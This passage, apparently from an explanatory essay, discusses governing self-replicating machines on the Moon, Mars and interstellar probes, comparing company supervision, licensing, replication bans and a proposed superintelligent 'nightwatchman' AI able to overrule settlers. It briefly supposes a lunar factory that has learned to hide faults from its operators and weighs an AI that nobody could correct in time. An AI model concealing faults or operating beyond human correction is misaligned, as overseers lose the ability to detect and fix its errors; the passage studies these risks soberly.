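Supervision could be left to the companies that develop the machines, which know them best and can correct a fault without waiting for an official. For a laboratory test with parts that people supply, ordinary company safety rules may be enough. On the Moon, however, outsiders would learn that a limit on a machine had been disabled only if the company told them, and the company itself might not know if its factory had learned to hide faults. Because the treaties make governments pay for damage, a company also has less reason to be careful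 unless national law makes it repay them.

The best choice for the Moon is to license these machines and forbid full replication until the safeguards have been shown to work. A ban alone would still allow thousands of copies as long as somebody kept sending parts. Without the ban, a factory could reach the point where it no longer needed deliveries, and licensing would then lose its strongest check. Mars could use the same rules with smaller shipments of parts, since no one could visit quickly to investigate a suspicious report.

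Neither arrangement would work for probes sent to other stars, because no one could withdraw a licence after the probes left. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose requiring a high degree of international consensus for such missions. They think countries might accept this now because few have any interest in the matter yet. A breach would be detectable only while someone was building or launching the probe, and a small probe would be much easier to hide than a lunar factory.

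Delaney and Taylor propose that each probe carry its own supervisor, a superintelligent AI they call a nightwatchman, with enough power to overrule everyone in the new settlement. It would stop the settlers from seizing other people's resources, causing suffering on a vast scale or endangering other star systems, but otherwise leave them to govern themselves. Any probe the settlers sent onward would have to carry a copy of it.

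The nightwatchmen would solve the problem of distance, but nobody could correct them in time if they went wrong. Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that identical nightwatchmen could all share one fault, while using different designs would increase the chance that at least one was flawed. A mistake in their rules could also last indefinitely. Keeping the expected number of failures across 100 billion stars below one would require each nightwatchman to have a lifetime failure rate below one in 100 billion. Delaney and Taylor say they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow set of rules. Nobody can give such guarantees for any advanced AI today, so for now the only enforceable rule for self-replicating interstellar probes is a ban on launching them.
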